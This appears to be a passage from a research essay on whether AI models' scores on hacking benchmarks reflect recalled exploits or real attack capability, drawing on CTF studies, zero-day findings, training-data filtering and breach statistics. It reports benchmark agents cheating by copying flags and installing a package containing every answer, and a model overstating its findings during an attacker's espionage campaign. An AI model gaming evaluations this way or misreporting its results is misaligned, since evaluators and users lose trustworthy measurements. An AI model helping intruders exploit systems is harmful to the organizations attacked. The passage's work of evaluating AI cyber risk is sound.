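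Harding and Sharadin's account only partly supports the contamination argument, because they also distinguish general abilities from specific ones, which hold in a particular setting. If an auctioneer only ever receives vases that Kevin has seen before, Kevin would be worth hiring, because he can detect forgeries in that auction house even though he lacks the general ability to detect them. Similarly, they say, a model that succeeds by repeating its training data has a specific ability in any setting where every case it is given was in that data.

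Memorized exploits may help an attacker who targets old flaws in unpatched systems, but how much they help depends on how closely each target matches the system the exploit was written for. Two servers with the same flaw may run different versions, sit behind different defences or use different settings. Carlini and colleagues say that their Linux exploits would probably break if someone recompiled the kernel with other options. A model that remembered only the text of such an exploit may therefore fail when the target differs from the original.

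Harding and Sharadin make reliability a condition of having any capability, and they regard a single hand-picked success as weak evidence. Even the narrow ability to exploit one well-known flaw therefore requires reliability across the systems with that flaw. One break-in on the standard test setup shows that the exploit works there. To show that the model can use the exploit on real networks, a tester would have to vary the software version, the defences and the rest of the network, and see how often the exploit still works.

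Harding and Sharadin let how reliable a model must be depend on the capability, and say that for some harmful capabilities a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern. The Illinois group similarly remarks that an attacker only needs to succeed once. This is a fair point when attempts take few resources and nobody is watching, but it is weaker when failed attempts alert the defenders or crash the target.

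### Recalling an exploit and being able to write one

The easiest part of the argument to support is the claim that a model can succeed by recall without being able to attack unseen flaws. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced the flag for a program it had never managed to download. Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case outside security, where researchers testing GPT-4's grasp of cause and effect found that it had memorized most of a standard set of test questions. It could have answered those questions well whether or not it understood causation.

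But a model that could have succeeded without the ability may still have it. Kevin might know every vase in the auction house and also be an excellent judge of forgeries. His record with familiar vases doesn't show whether he is, and treating it as proof that he is a fraud would be as bad a mistake as treating it as proof of his expertise.

In their Linux tests, for example, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked which ones looked exploitable. The model picked 40. They then asked it to use each of these flaws in an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

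Many of these flaws were old enough for the training data to include discussions of them. Carlini and colleagues concede that the model might have drawn on prior knowledge, but don't believe it did. Their reason is that it had written equally sophisticated exploits for zero-days, where there was nothing to remember.

This is good evidence that the model did not *need* to remember the exploits. It is weaker evidence that the model wrote them without remembering anything, because a model that can do without a walkthrough may still use one when it has one, and in a few cases this model did refer to published walkthroughs. For most purposes the first conclusion is the one that matters, because if the model can write exploits of this quality for new flaws, it makes little difference whether it relied on memory for the old ones.

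The comparison depends on the zero-day exploits being as sophisticated as Carlini and colleagues say, which outsiders could not check at the time of publication. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, so they withheld the details. They replaced some of the reports and exploits with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a document, which will let readers confirm later that Anthropic already had the document in April. The hashes don't show whether the exploits work or how sophisticated they are.

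The argument also risks discounting real capability, since remembered techniques still help with a zero-day. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the server. Carlini and colleagues note that although the flaw was previously unknown, the method of exploiting it was standard. They add that most humans who find and exploit vulnerabilities don't invent new techniques either.

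Angulo and colleagues use the term distributional contamination for tests whose items are new but follow a pattern that is very common in the training data. A model may then get the right answer by following the pattern, without the reasoning the test is supposed to require. The FreeBSD test was meant to measure whether a model could find an unknown flaw and exploit it with a standard method. Knowing the method is therefore part of the ability being tested, so the exploit shouldn't be classified as distributional contamination.

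Distributional contamination is a more serious problem for small artificial puzzles. The flaw in these puzzles may always be in the same sort of place, so a model can learn where to look without learning anything useful about real software. Angulo and colleagues suggest that testers choose in advance a set of changes that should not affect the ability being tested, such as new names and numbers, and report scores with and without them. A drop larger than chance would explain would be evidence that the model was relying on the pattern.

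### Removing recalled successes or discounting them

Even if recalled successes are no evidence of the ability being tested, an evaluator can remove them from a score in two ways, which give different results. Suppose a model solves 12 of 20 tasks, a score of 60%, and the evaluator knows that 5 of the 12 solutions came from memory. Counting those five as failures gives 7 out of 20, or 35%. Dropping the five tasks gives 7 out of 15, or 47%.

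Counting the tasks solved from memory as failures assumes that the model could not have solved them otherwise, and nobody has tested that. Harding and Sharadin's procedure drops these tasks, on the grounds that an output not explained by an attempt at the task is neither a success nor a failure at it. This is more sensible, but it assumes that the remaining 15 tasks are a fair sample, and they may not be. Famous flaws are often famous partly because they are easy to exploit, so a test without them will tend to be harder than the original. If an evaluator has to drop most of the tasks, the few left can't support much of a conclusion, as Harding and Sharadin also point out.

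Both methods require the evaluator to know which successes came from memory, but evaluators usually don't, because recalling an exploit leaves no command in the log. Discounting is more practical because it only requires an estimate of how likely the model was to remember the exploit.

In a hypothetical case, a model that can exploit new flaws solves 80% of unfamiliar tasks, and a model that can't solves 10%. A success on an unfamiliar task is then eight times as likely from the able model as from the unable one, so it is strong evidence of ability. If the exploit is instead so famous that either model has a 70% chance of recalling it, and each relies on its own ability when it doesn't, the able model succeeds 94% of the time and the unable one 73%. A success is then only 1.3 times as likely from the able model, which makes it very weak evidence of ability.

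Recall makes successes much less informative but leaves failures exactly as informative as before. On unfamiliar tasks, the unable model fails 90% of the time and the able one 20%, a ratio of 4.5. With the famous exploit, they fail 27% and 6% of the time, and the ratio is still 4.5. So a test full of old exploits can help show that a model *lacks* an ability, even when it is nearly useless for showing that the model has it. This assumes that both models are equally likely to remember the exploit and are making an honest effort.

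Published scores rarely come with the information a reader would need to make such a discount. Angulo and colleagues had two people review one evaluation in each of a set of reports on AI models. Of the 38 reports in the final sample, only 5% fully described what the evaluators had done to keep test items out of the training data, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination that the study distinguishes. The two reviewers often disagreed on classifications, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they agreed that many of the kinds of contamination were hardly ever mentioned.

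Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem. Angulo and colleagues point out that a private test built from public material is contaminated from the start, and they name cybersecurity as a field where this is endemic. For example, if the way into a secret simulated company is Log4Shell, a model may already know the exploit from its training data.

Zero-days avoid this problem, which is why Carlini and colleagues turned to them, but they are awkward to test with. Evaluators can't share them until somebody has fixed them, so until then other laboratories can't run the same test on their own models. Once the details are public, the flaw is an n-day and may end up in the next model's training data. A search for unknown flaws also has no fixed list of answers, so nobody can say what fraction the model missed. Nor does it measure how well the model can use the old exploits it remembers.

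## How much of measured success comes from memory

An evaluator who wants to discount remembered exploits needs to know roughly how common they are. Some published results show no sign of memory, while others suggest it could account for more than half of a model's successes. The results vary this much partly because researchers compared tasks of unequal difficulty and partly because they measured different kinds of memory.

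### Old challenges and new ones

A model whose training data contained solutions to old CTF challenges should do better on those challenges than on unpublished ones. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested this in *CTFusion* by entering AI agents in five live CTF competitions in 2025. They also ran the agents on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of competition challenges from 2017 to 2023, many of which have public write-ups. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each ran in two agent programs, with three attempts per challenge and a budget of about $3 per attempt.

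On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. All six combinations of model and agent program did better on the old set. If memory explained the entire gap, it would account for more than half of the successes on the old challenges.

But the new challenges may have been harder. Lee and colleagues checked this using the website CTFtime's weights for whole competitions, and judged the two sets "broadly comparable" in difficulty. They admit that this measure is coarse, since it doesn't rate individual challenges, and they call their result suggestive. The live results also rest on few successes. The percentages imply about 176 live challenges, of which each combination solved only 9 to 17.

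Lee and colleagues held difficulty constant by rerunning two of the models on the old set of challenges, with an added instruction not to use any pre-trained knowledge of the assignment and to rely only on their own reasoning. The number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a drop of 29%. They infer that a significant portion of the original successes probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

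This is weak evidence, because a model can't switch off its memory on request. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, or distracted them, and the study has no neutral instruction of similar length for comparison. The difference could also be due to chance, since one this large would turn up about one time in ten if the results were independent and the instruction had no effect.

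Lee and colleagues also gave one of the agent programs a web-search tool, and its score on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 71 cases of cheating in the logs. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other eight. One agent installed a public software package containing the flag for every challenge in the collection.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists these 71 cases as "memorization events" and reports that success fell by 29% once they were removed. Both statements are mistaken, because the agent looked the solutions up on the web and the 29% comes from the separate experiment with the extra instruction.

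*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of CTFusion. It tested 17 models on 150 cryptography challenges from past CTF competitions. Official solutions to 85 were available online, and the other 65 had none. All 17 models did worse on the challenges with solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, solved 40 of the 85 with solutions (47%) and 44 of the 65 without (68%). The published table lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10.59% on both sets, but this looks like an error, because the table also gives its counts as 9 of 85 and 9 of 65, and 9 of 65 is 13.8%.

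The comparison cannot support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the scores. Having seen a solution is unlikely to make a challenge harder, so the lower scores on the 85 challenges with published solutions must have another cause, most likely that those challenges were harder to begin with. If so, memory could have raised the scores a good deal without closing the gap. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro might have solved only 30% of those challenges if the solutions had never been published.

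The two groups also don't separate familiar challenges from unfamiliar ones very well. Players post their own write-ups, so a challenge without an official solution may still have an unofficial one. 102 of the 150 challenges date from 2024 or 2025, so some solutions may have appeared too late to be in the models' training data.

Wang and colleagues had data that could have helped separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty. To estimate human expert performance, they collected the top ten competitors' results on 100 of the challenges. These competitors played before any official solutions came out. If they also did worse on the challenges that later got official solutions, those challenges were harder, and the gap in their results would roughly show how much worse the models should have done on them without memory.

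### Known flaws before and after the cutoff

CTF challenges are artificial, so a comparison using real vulnerabilities would be more relevant to the dispute about exploits. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *PentestEval*, using nine models, most from 2024 and early 2025. They built 12 vulnerable systems containing 291 weaknesses, 208 of them public CVEs. Depending on the model, 72 to 197 of these CVEs were public before its knowledge cutoff. They compared each model's scores on tasks involving these older CVEs with its scores on all other tasks. They found that models did not consistently score higher on the older CVEs and concluded that exposure to public vulnerability information had little effect.

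In the results, all nine models were better at finding weaknesses that might affect the target with the older CVEs, but worse at writing working exploits for them. GPT-4o's exploits, for example, worked 6% of the time for the older CVEs and 55% of the time for everything else.

Neither pattern is good evidence about memory, because "everything else" combines CVEs published after the cutoff with 83 weaknesses that have no public CVE, a category that includes weak passwords and misconfigured services. For Qwen-Plus, whose cutoff is March 2025, only 11 of the 94 weaknesses in this group were newer CVEs. The comparison is therefore mostly between CVEs and other kinds of weakness.

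That could produce both patterns even if the models remembered nothing. A CVE is easy to find because it has an entry in a public database, and the models were writing web searches for this task. A weak password has no such entry but takes little skill to exploit.

The exploit-writing task also required little recall. Yang and colleagues put the details of each flaw in the prompt, including a proof of concept, to measure how well a model applied that information to a particular target. The models often did this poorly. One exploit needed twelve parameters, and GPT-4o supplied four. The results are useful evidence about adaptation and suggest that a published example was not enough for models of that period, but they can't show how much a remembered exploit helps a model that isn't given those details.

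A cleaner comparison would use CVEs alone, taken from shortly before and after a model's training cutoff and matched by type and difficulty. The tester would name the flaw but provide no proof of concept or internet access. Even then, the CVE date would sometimes be misleading, as it was for Log4Shell.

### Reading the log of each run

A log can sometimes show whether a particular success came from memory, but comparing groups of tasks can't. Milner and colleagues ran six of the strongest models then available, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, on 240 challenges from four existing collections. The models obtained 1,056 flags. The researchers used AI judges to check whether a model had attacked the target before the flag appeared.

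| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It attacked the target and the flag appeared afterwards | 770 | 72.9% |
| It computed the flag in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| The flag was exposed, so no attack was necessary | 151 | 14.3% |
| It recalled the flag | 9 | 0.9% |
| It looked the flag up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The counts for attacks and look-ups follow from the totals that Milner and colleagues published.

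Demonstrated attacks accounted for between 62% and 87% of the flags, depending on the collection. Most of the remaining 13% to 38% were flags that the model computed or that were exposed in the test environment, so this remainder is not the share due to memory. An exposed flag is a fault in the test that inflates the score, but it would help a model with no relevant memories just as much. The size of this problem varied far more between collections than between models. In Cybench, 31% of the flags had neither an attack nor a valid computation behind them, compared with 8.6% in CTFTiny.

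The AI judges seem fairly reliable. Security researchers reviewed a sample of 92 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a real attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that none was visible.

In these tests, models rarely produced a remembered flag. But the nine cases in the table are all remembered answers, and a model can also remember how to solve a challenge. It will then normally carry out the solution by writing a script, running it against the target and reading the flag from the output. The judges correctly record a demonstrated attack, because the attack happened. The log may look the same whether the model worked out the script itself or remembered it from a write-up.

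Sonnet 4.5's attack on the simulated Equifax network would also pass this check, although the model probably recalled the exploit. The 770 attacks in the table therefore include an unknown number that relied on remembered exploits or solutions. Judging from the logs alone, such memories could have helped capture under 1% of the flags or well over 70%. If general techniques also count as memory, the share is probably close to 100%, since a model learns how software goes wrong from its training.

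Reading the logs more closely could narrow this range a little. Milner and colleagues found that the models spent 52% of their steps gathering information about the target and only 15% exploiting it. A run that went straight to a complicated, correct exploit would stand out, but it wouldn't prove recall, because some challenges need little investigation. And a model that has memorized the solution might still gather information first.

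### The same flaw in different software

Testers can make a remembered exploit less useful by writing the flaw it targets into another program that does a similar job. The published exploit would then usually fail, because the file names, inputs and program structure are different. Someone who understood the flaw could still find it and write a new exploit.

If a model succeeded against the original program and failed against the new one, it was probably relying on remembered details. Comparing the two programs controls for difficulty better than comparing two unrelated sets of challenges, but imperfectly, because the same mistake can be easier to spot in one program than in another. Like other tests with new targets, this comparison doesn't detect remembered techniques.

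*ZeroDayBench* also prevents models from relying on remembered answers. Models must find and patch 22 novel critical vulnerabilities in open-source software. The models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, were all released between September and December 2025 and could not yet solve the tasks on their own.

The result doesn't show that these models' successes on older tests came from memory. Finding an undisclosed flaw is harder than exploiting one that the tester has already pointed out, and a model that finds the flaw can still fail by writing a bad patch. To isolate the effect of memory, testers would also need the same models' scores on equivalent flaws that were in their training data.

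The result also no longer describes what models can do. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was finding previously unknown flaws in real software and writing exploits for them.

### Removing attack material from the training data

All the methods so far try to infer from a model's performance what it has memorized. A developer can instead change what the model had the chance to learn. The Beijing company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026). Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let anyone with enough computing power run or modify it. The company wanted to make the model less useful for cyberattacks while preserving its general programming ability.

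According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from the model's training text and code and from its reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot then tested models internally on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled setting. The filtered model scored 81%, and a version without these precautions scored 90.5%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

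The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still scored about nine-tenths as high as the original. If the two versions were otherwise alike, this comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than those between old and new challenges, because it used the same test for both versions.

However, the missing 9.5 points don't measure only recalled exploits. Moonshot removed practice as well as reading material, and a model that has read about attacks but never practised them may well be worse at carrying them out. The removed text presumably also explained general techniques.

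There are several possible explanations for the 81% that remained:

- Much of the work of exploiting a flaw is reading code, running programs and fixing errors, and the model could learn all of this from ordinary programming material.
- The filter may have missed a good deal. Bug reports and code histories are full of information about old vulnerabilities, and a developer can't remove all of it without also damaging the model's programming ability.
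- The filtered model may have worked out exploits that the unfiltered version would have recalled.
- The test may have offered little opportunity for recall. If most of its vulnerabilities were new, neither version had an exploit to remember. The same filtering might have cost far more on a test made up of famous old CVEs.

Moonshot's figures don't distinguish between these possibilities. They show that the model could pass most of this test without the material Moonshot managed to remove, but they don't show whether the unfiltered version relied on that material.

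Unless Moonshot also filtered the previous model's data, that model probably trained on many well-known exploits that were public long before either model existed. It still scored only 33%. The increase from 33% to 81% is about five times the loss from filtering, which suggests that general improvements in the model mattered much more on this test than access to attack material.

### Using a memory and needing it

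The share of a model's success that comes from memory depends on how it is measured. Suppose a model solves eight of ten tasks. In six of the eight it starts from an exploit it remembers, but in five of those six it could have worked out an exploit anyway. Memory played a part in 75% of its successes, but only one of the eight, or 12.5%, depended on it. If the model ran every exploit against its target, a search of the logs for remembered flags would find none, giving a figure of 0%.

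Some of the disagreement between the studies is of this kind. Milner and colleagues counted cases where a model produced a flag from memory without an attack, and these are rare. Moonshot's filtering comes closer to measuring how many successes depended on attack material. Neither result estimates how often a model uses a remembered exploit, which is probably more common than either suggests.

The rest of the disagreement has more to do with difficulty. If the new challenges in CTFusion were harder than the old ones, the gap in scores exaggerates the effect of memory. In AICrypto, the challenges with public solutions were probably the harder ones, which would hide the effect. Both results could be accurate even if memory helped the models by the same amount in each.

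A single success can't always be divided between memory and skill. In the Equifax simulation, the model needed both the exploit it remembered and the scan that showed the server ran Struts, so we can't assign a percentage of the break-in to memory.

There is therefore no single share of success that comes from memory, but an evaluator could estimate how many points a particular model would lose on a particular test if its training data had contained no exploits for the flaws in that test. The loss would be larger for a test of famous flaws than for one of obscure flaws. It could shrink as models improve, even if they remember more exploits, because a stronger model can work out more of what it would otherwise have to recall.

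For the largest models, only the developer can directly measure how much success comes from memory, because this requires retraining the model without the exploits. Outsiders could run the experiment on small models with public training data, but those models may be too weak to exploit much even when the exploits are in that data. For the strongest models, outsiders will mostly have to compare success rates on carefully matched flaws disclosed before and after the training cutoff.

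## The argument that recall is real attack capability

The owner of an unpatched server has little reason to care whether an attacking model remembered its exploit or worked it out, because the attacker gets in either way. People who take this view think that an evaluator who subtracts memory from a score is throwing away part of what makes the model dangerous. Their argument goes like this:

1. Attackers do much of their harm through known flaws.
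2. Many systems stay unpatched long after those flaws become public.
3. Breaking into such systems takes reliable reproduction of known exploits, not invention.
4. So a model that can reproduce known exploits raises the risk of attacks, wherever it learned them.

This argument is about what attackers do, whereas the contamination argument was about what a test score is evidence of. Data on real attacks can therefore test this argument, but most of the data come from security companies, which mainly see their own customers' systems.

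### How many break-ins use known flaws

Only about a third of break-ins start with an exploit, whether for an old or new flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, puts the share at 32% of the 2025 investigations in which the way in was known. Voice phishing, where a caller talks an employee into giving access, came second at 11%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that 31% of the breaches in Verizon's yearly study started with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), the most common way in was a valid account or a login without a second factor, at 43.9% of incidents.

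These shares probably understate the role of exploits. An attacker who enters with a stolen password may still need an exploit to gain higher privileges. Another 10% of Mandiant's cases began with access that a different group had already gained, possibly through an exploit.

It is less clear that those exploits mostly target known flaws, and some of the best recent evidence goes against the argument. The three vulnerabilities Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports counts by Google's threat analysts, who call a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was available. In 2025 attackers exploited an average of 10.5 vulnerabilities a month, of which eight, or about three-quarters, were zero-days. In the first eight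 months of 2026 the average was 18 a month, of which 11, or about 60%, were zero-days.

The number of n-days is growing faster, though. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026. Much of the smaller rise in zero-days also came from August 2026, which had 22, while the other seven months averaged about nine.

More importantly, these figures count flaws rather than attacks. Mandiant reports that at least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the April 2025 patch, and that Google tracked six more exploiting it afterwards. For the Microsoft flaw, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports at least two groups before the patch and three after. Google counts each flaw as one zero-day, although more of the known groups exploited it as an n-day. The number of groups doesn't show how many victims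 each one had, and the early groups may have reached the most valuable targets first.

The counts can't be turned into a share of attacks without knowing how often attackers used each flaw. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) concludes from earlier studies that the vast majority of attacks use a mechanism already available to the attacker rather than being tailored to particular targets. Such ready-made attacks can contain a zero-day that someone else found, but most of them probably use flaws that have been public for some time.

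### Old flaws and fresh ones

N-days can be a week or ten years old, but a model is likely to remember exploits only for those disclosed before its knowledge cutoff. The argument that recall matters therefore depends on attackers using older N-days.

Much of the recent data measures how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. Most exploitation begins too soon after disclosure for a model to have trained on the disclosure, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) gives an average of three days or less for high-severity flaws. In February 2026, for example, one group was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were exploiting it by the seventh day. A model that helped any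 of these groups would have had to look the exploit up or work it out.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Rapid7 found that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its addition to this list fell from 8.5 days to 5 in a year, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher than the median because some vulnerabilities are added long after publication, so attackers sometimes start exploiting old vulnerabilities they had apparently ignored.

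All these figures measure when exploitation started, so they don't show whether a flaw that attackers first used after three days is still useful to them after three years. The Google count has the same limitation because it covers only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the period. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, puts that count at 141 for the first eight months of 2026. Someone who used Log4Shell to break into a company this summer would not have added to the total.

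The data support the claim that known flaws cause a lot of harm, and they show that attackers quickly exploit new ones. But they give little evidence of how much harm still comes from flaws old enough for a model to have memorized. That harm depends on how many systems remain vulnerable and whether attackers still target them.

### How long systems stay unpatched

In October 2026 the credit-rating company Moody's reported a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and 107 days for those without known exploitation. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, says that the figures come from February 2026 data from the security-ratings company Bitsight and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. They therefore don't directly show how long it takes to patch the flaws from 2017 or 2021 that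 models have memorized best.

A median of 87 days to patch gives plenty of time to an attacker who can act within a week, but it is less clear that it gives enough time to one who relies on a model's recall. Suppose that a model comes out six months after its knowledge cutoff, and that organizations patch at a constant rate, so that half of the remaining vulnerable systems get the fix every 87 days. When the model comes out, about 23% of systems would still have a flaw disclosed on the day of the cutoff. About 5% would still have it a year after disclosure, and about 0.02% after three years. If patching really worked like this, memorized exploits would soon have few targets left.

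Some systems get a patch promptly and others never get it. Almost three years after Log4j was patched, 12% of Java applications still had vulnerable versions of it. That is an extreme case, but it shows how badly a median patching time can mislead about the slowest systems, which are the only ones that matter to an attacker who relies on old exploits.

Patching also appears to be getting slower. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the average time to patch rose by almost two weeks. Verizon's researchers blame this more than AI for the growth in break-ins through vulnerabilities. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says that the security company Qualys supplied them with over a billion patching records for flaws on CISA's list. Qualys sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. But one would expect patching to slow,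 because disclosures doubled between January and July 2026, to more than 10,000 a month, while the number of people who install patches did not double.

### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Many attackers keep exploiting old flaws instead of switching to new ones. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) offers an economic explanation. In the model, an attacker wants to break into large numbers of computers and doesn't much care which. Developing a new exploit costs a lot up front, while reusing an old one costs very little, so the attacker keeps using the old exploit until it is no longer profitable.

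In the model, *N*θe<sup>−λ*t*</sup> computers are still vulnerable to an exploit after time *t*, where *N* is the number of target computers, θ is the fraction that had the flaw at the start, and λ is the rate at which owners patch or otherwise protect them. The attacker's income shrinks along with this number. A new exploit adds income only from computers that the old one could not reach.

Suppose 10,000 computers run the same old version of a program, and an attacker already has a reliable exploit for it. A second exploit, for another flaw in that version, would reach the same computers, so the attacker has no reason to acquire it. Allodi and colleagues predict that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit reliably, and wait more than 100 days between new exploits.

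The researchers tested this on records collected in July 2013 from over a million computers running Symantec security software, with up to three years of detected attacks for each computer. They matched the attacks to CVE numbers and compared pairs of attacks on similar systems to see whether the later attack used the same vulnerability as the earlier one. When the attacks were less than about 800 days apart, the later one was more likely to repeat the vulnerability than to switch. At 1,000 days apart, the exploit was still the same in about 20% of cases.

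The main exception to the prediction of one exploit per version was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The published exploit for one was essentially a rearrangement of the exploit for the other, with different variable names. The second exploit took almost no work to write, so the exception fits the theory quite well. It is also a real-world example of the kind of adaptation that should be easy for a model that has memorized the first exploit.

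This is the best evidence here that old exploits stay useful for years, but it has several weaknesses:

- The data are 13 years old. Automatic updates have since become more common, and attackers have become faster.
- Symantec's software could only record attacks that it recognized. It would have missed many new exploits, which makes old ones look more common than they were.
- The model is about mass attackers. Allodi and colleagues explicitly distinguish them from groups that study a few valuable targets and look for zero-days to use against them.
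- Other explanations are possible. Perhaps only a few people had the skill to write exploits, and they were working as fast as they could.

The theory also raises a problem for the argument. It predicts reuse because new exploits take a lot of work, and AI could remove most of that work. As the work falls towards zero, the work-averse attacker becomes one who can add a new exploit at any time, even for a small gain. A model that can only recall old exploits does little to reduce this work, but attackers with a model that can also write new ones may stop behaving like the attackers of 2013. The faster growth in n-days in 2026 would fit this. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to study patches and proof-of-concept code, though they don't claim to have shown it.

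### What AI-assisted attackers have done so far

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation, with humans stepping in for a handful of decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a target to attacking it.

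The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, including network scanners, password crackers and frameworks for attacking databases. It wrote software to let Claude run these tools and track the results, but developed little malware of its own. This is good evidence that attackers don't need to invent new tools, since a state-backed group could presumably have paid for more original ones and evidently didn't think it necessary.

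It is weaker evidence about recall. Much of the attack knowledge was built into the tools, so Claude needed to know how to use them and interpret their output, which is closer to remembering a technique than an exploit. Anthropic also reported that Claude researched and wrote exploit code for flaws it found in the targets, but did not say how much of that code resembled published exploits.

Claude also overstated what it had found, claimed to have login details that didn't work, and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. These mistakes matter because the argument requires *reliable* reproduction. A false claim of success wastes the attacker's time, and a string of failed logins may alert the defenders. But these were the mistakes of a 2025 model, and it still broke into several organizations.

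Anthropic has since looked beyond a single campaign, studying 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and sharing some of the results with Verizon. According to TechTarget, under 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. theCUBE Research describes the figure more narrowly, as applying to malware development, and says the remaining cases used well-known techniques with many public examples.

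On either description, nearly all the observed activity was conventional. The sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch, and they may well be more inventive. A common technique is also much broader than a known exploit, since an attacker can use a very common technique, such as attacking a public web server, with a brand new flaw. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* also reports Verizon's warning that its own assessment might already be out of date. The data did not cover Claude Mythos Preview.

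### Are the important targets patched?

One objection is that old exploits only work on neglected systems, and that the organizations whose failure would do the most damage keep theirs well maintained. This objection has some merit, because a model that remembers every exploit published before 2025 still needs some other ability to threaten a fully updated server.

But large organizations have many servers, and an attacker may need only one that is out of date. Suppose a company has 100 servers facing the internet, each with a 99% chance of being up to date. If those chances were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one server was out of date. In practice they are not independent, because the same team usually manages many of the servers, so a well-run company will do better than this and a badly run one worse. Moody's analysts likewise say that organizations with large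 digital networks are particularly exposed.

The objection is stronger when the attacker has a particular target. Someone trying to break into one well-run bank may find no old vulnerabilities to exploit, but a criminal willing to steal from anyone can scan the internet for systems that still have them.

### Can defenders detect old exploits?

Once an exploit is public, security companies write rules that detect it in network traffic, so a recalled exploit may set off an alarm or get blocked where a new one would not. Allodi and colleagues think that if mass attackers use only one exploit per software version, a single rule can remove most of the risk to a system, and may be a better option than a patch that breaks something.

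A rule that recognizes any attempt to trigger the flaw is harder to get around than one that matches only the text of a published exploit. Allodi and colleagues note that attackers can disguise existing malware automatically within minutes, and say their own theory would need revising if detection of every variant became widespread. So the objection is strongest against a model that only recites exploits, and weaker against one that can adapt what it remembers.

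A rule also has to be running in the right place. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes attackers hiding in edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet, because these devices typically lack standard monitoring. Edge and security appliances accounted for 14% of the vulnerabilities exploited in the first eight months of 2026. In 2025, the organizations Mandiant investigated discovered the intrusion themselves in only 52% of cases. In the rest, an outsider or the attacker told them.

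Even a correct alarm may come too late. Some groups specialize in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and this handoff fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Nobody can read an alert and respond in 22 seconds, so a rule that only raises an alarm is much less useful than one that blocks the attack.

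### Do the worst attacks need new flaws?

A critic could accept these points and still argue that recall matters little for catastrophic attacks. Mandiant's investigations concern targeted attacks, and the three flaws exploited most often in them were zero-days. The pattern is similar for ransomware, which is often less selective. The security firm VulnCheck linked 39 CVEs to ransomware attacks in 2025. Attackers had exploited more than half of them as zero-days, and about a third still had no public exploit code in January 2026, so models had no published exploit to recall for those flaws.

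Past attacks partly support this argument, because some very damaging ones used known flaws. The Equifax attackers used a flaw that had been public for two months. WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched that March.

These cases support the argument only weakly. Two months is short compared with the usual gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release, so a model in use at the time of either attack probably would not have memorized the exploit. It would have had to look it up or work it out from the patch. The cases show that n-days can be catastrophic, which is a reason to worry about models that are good at exploiting n-days in general, but only a weak reason to worry about recall in particular.

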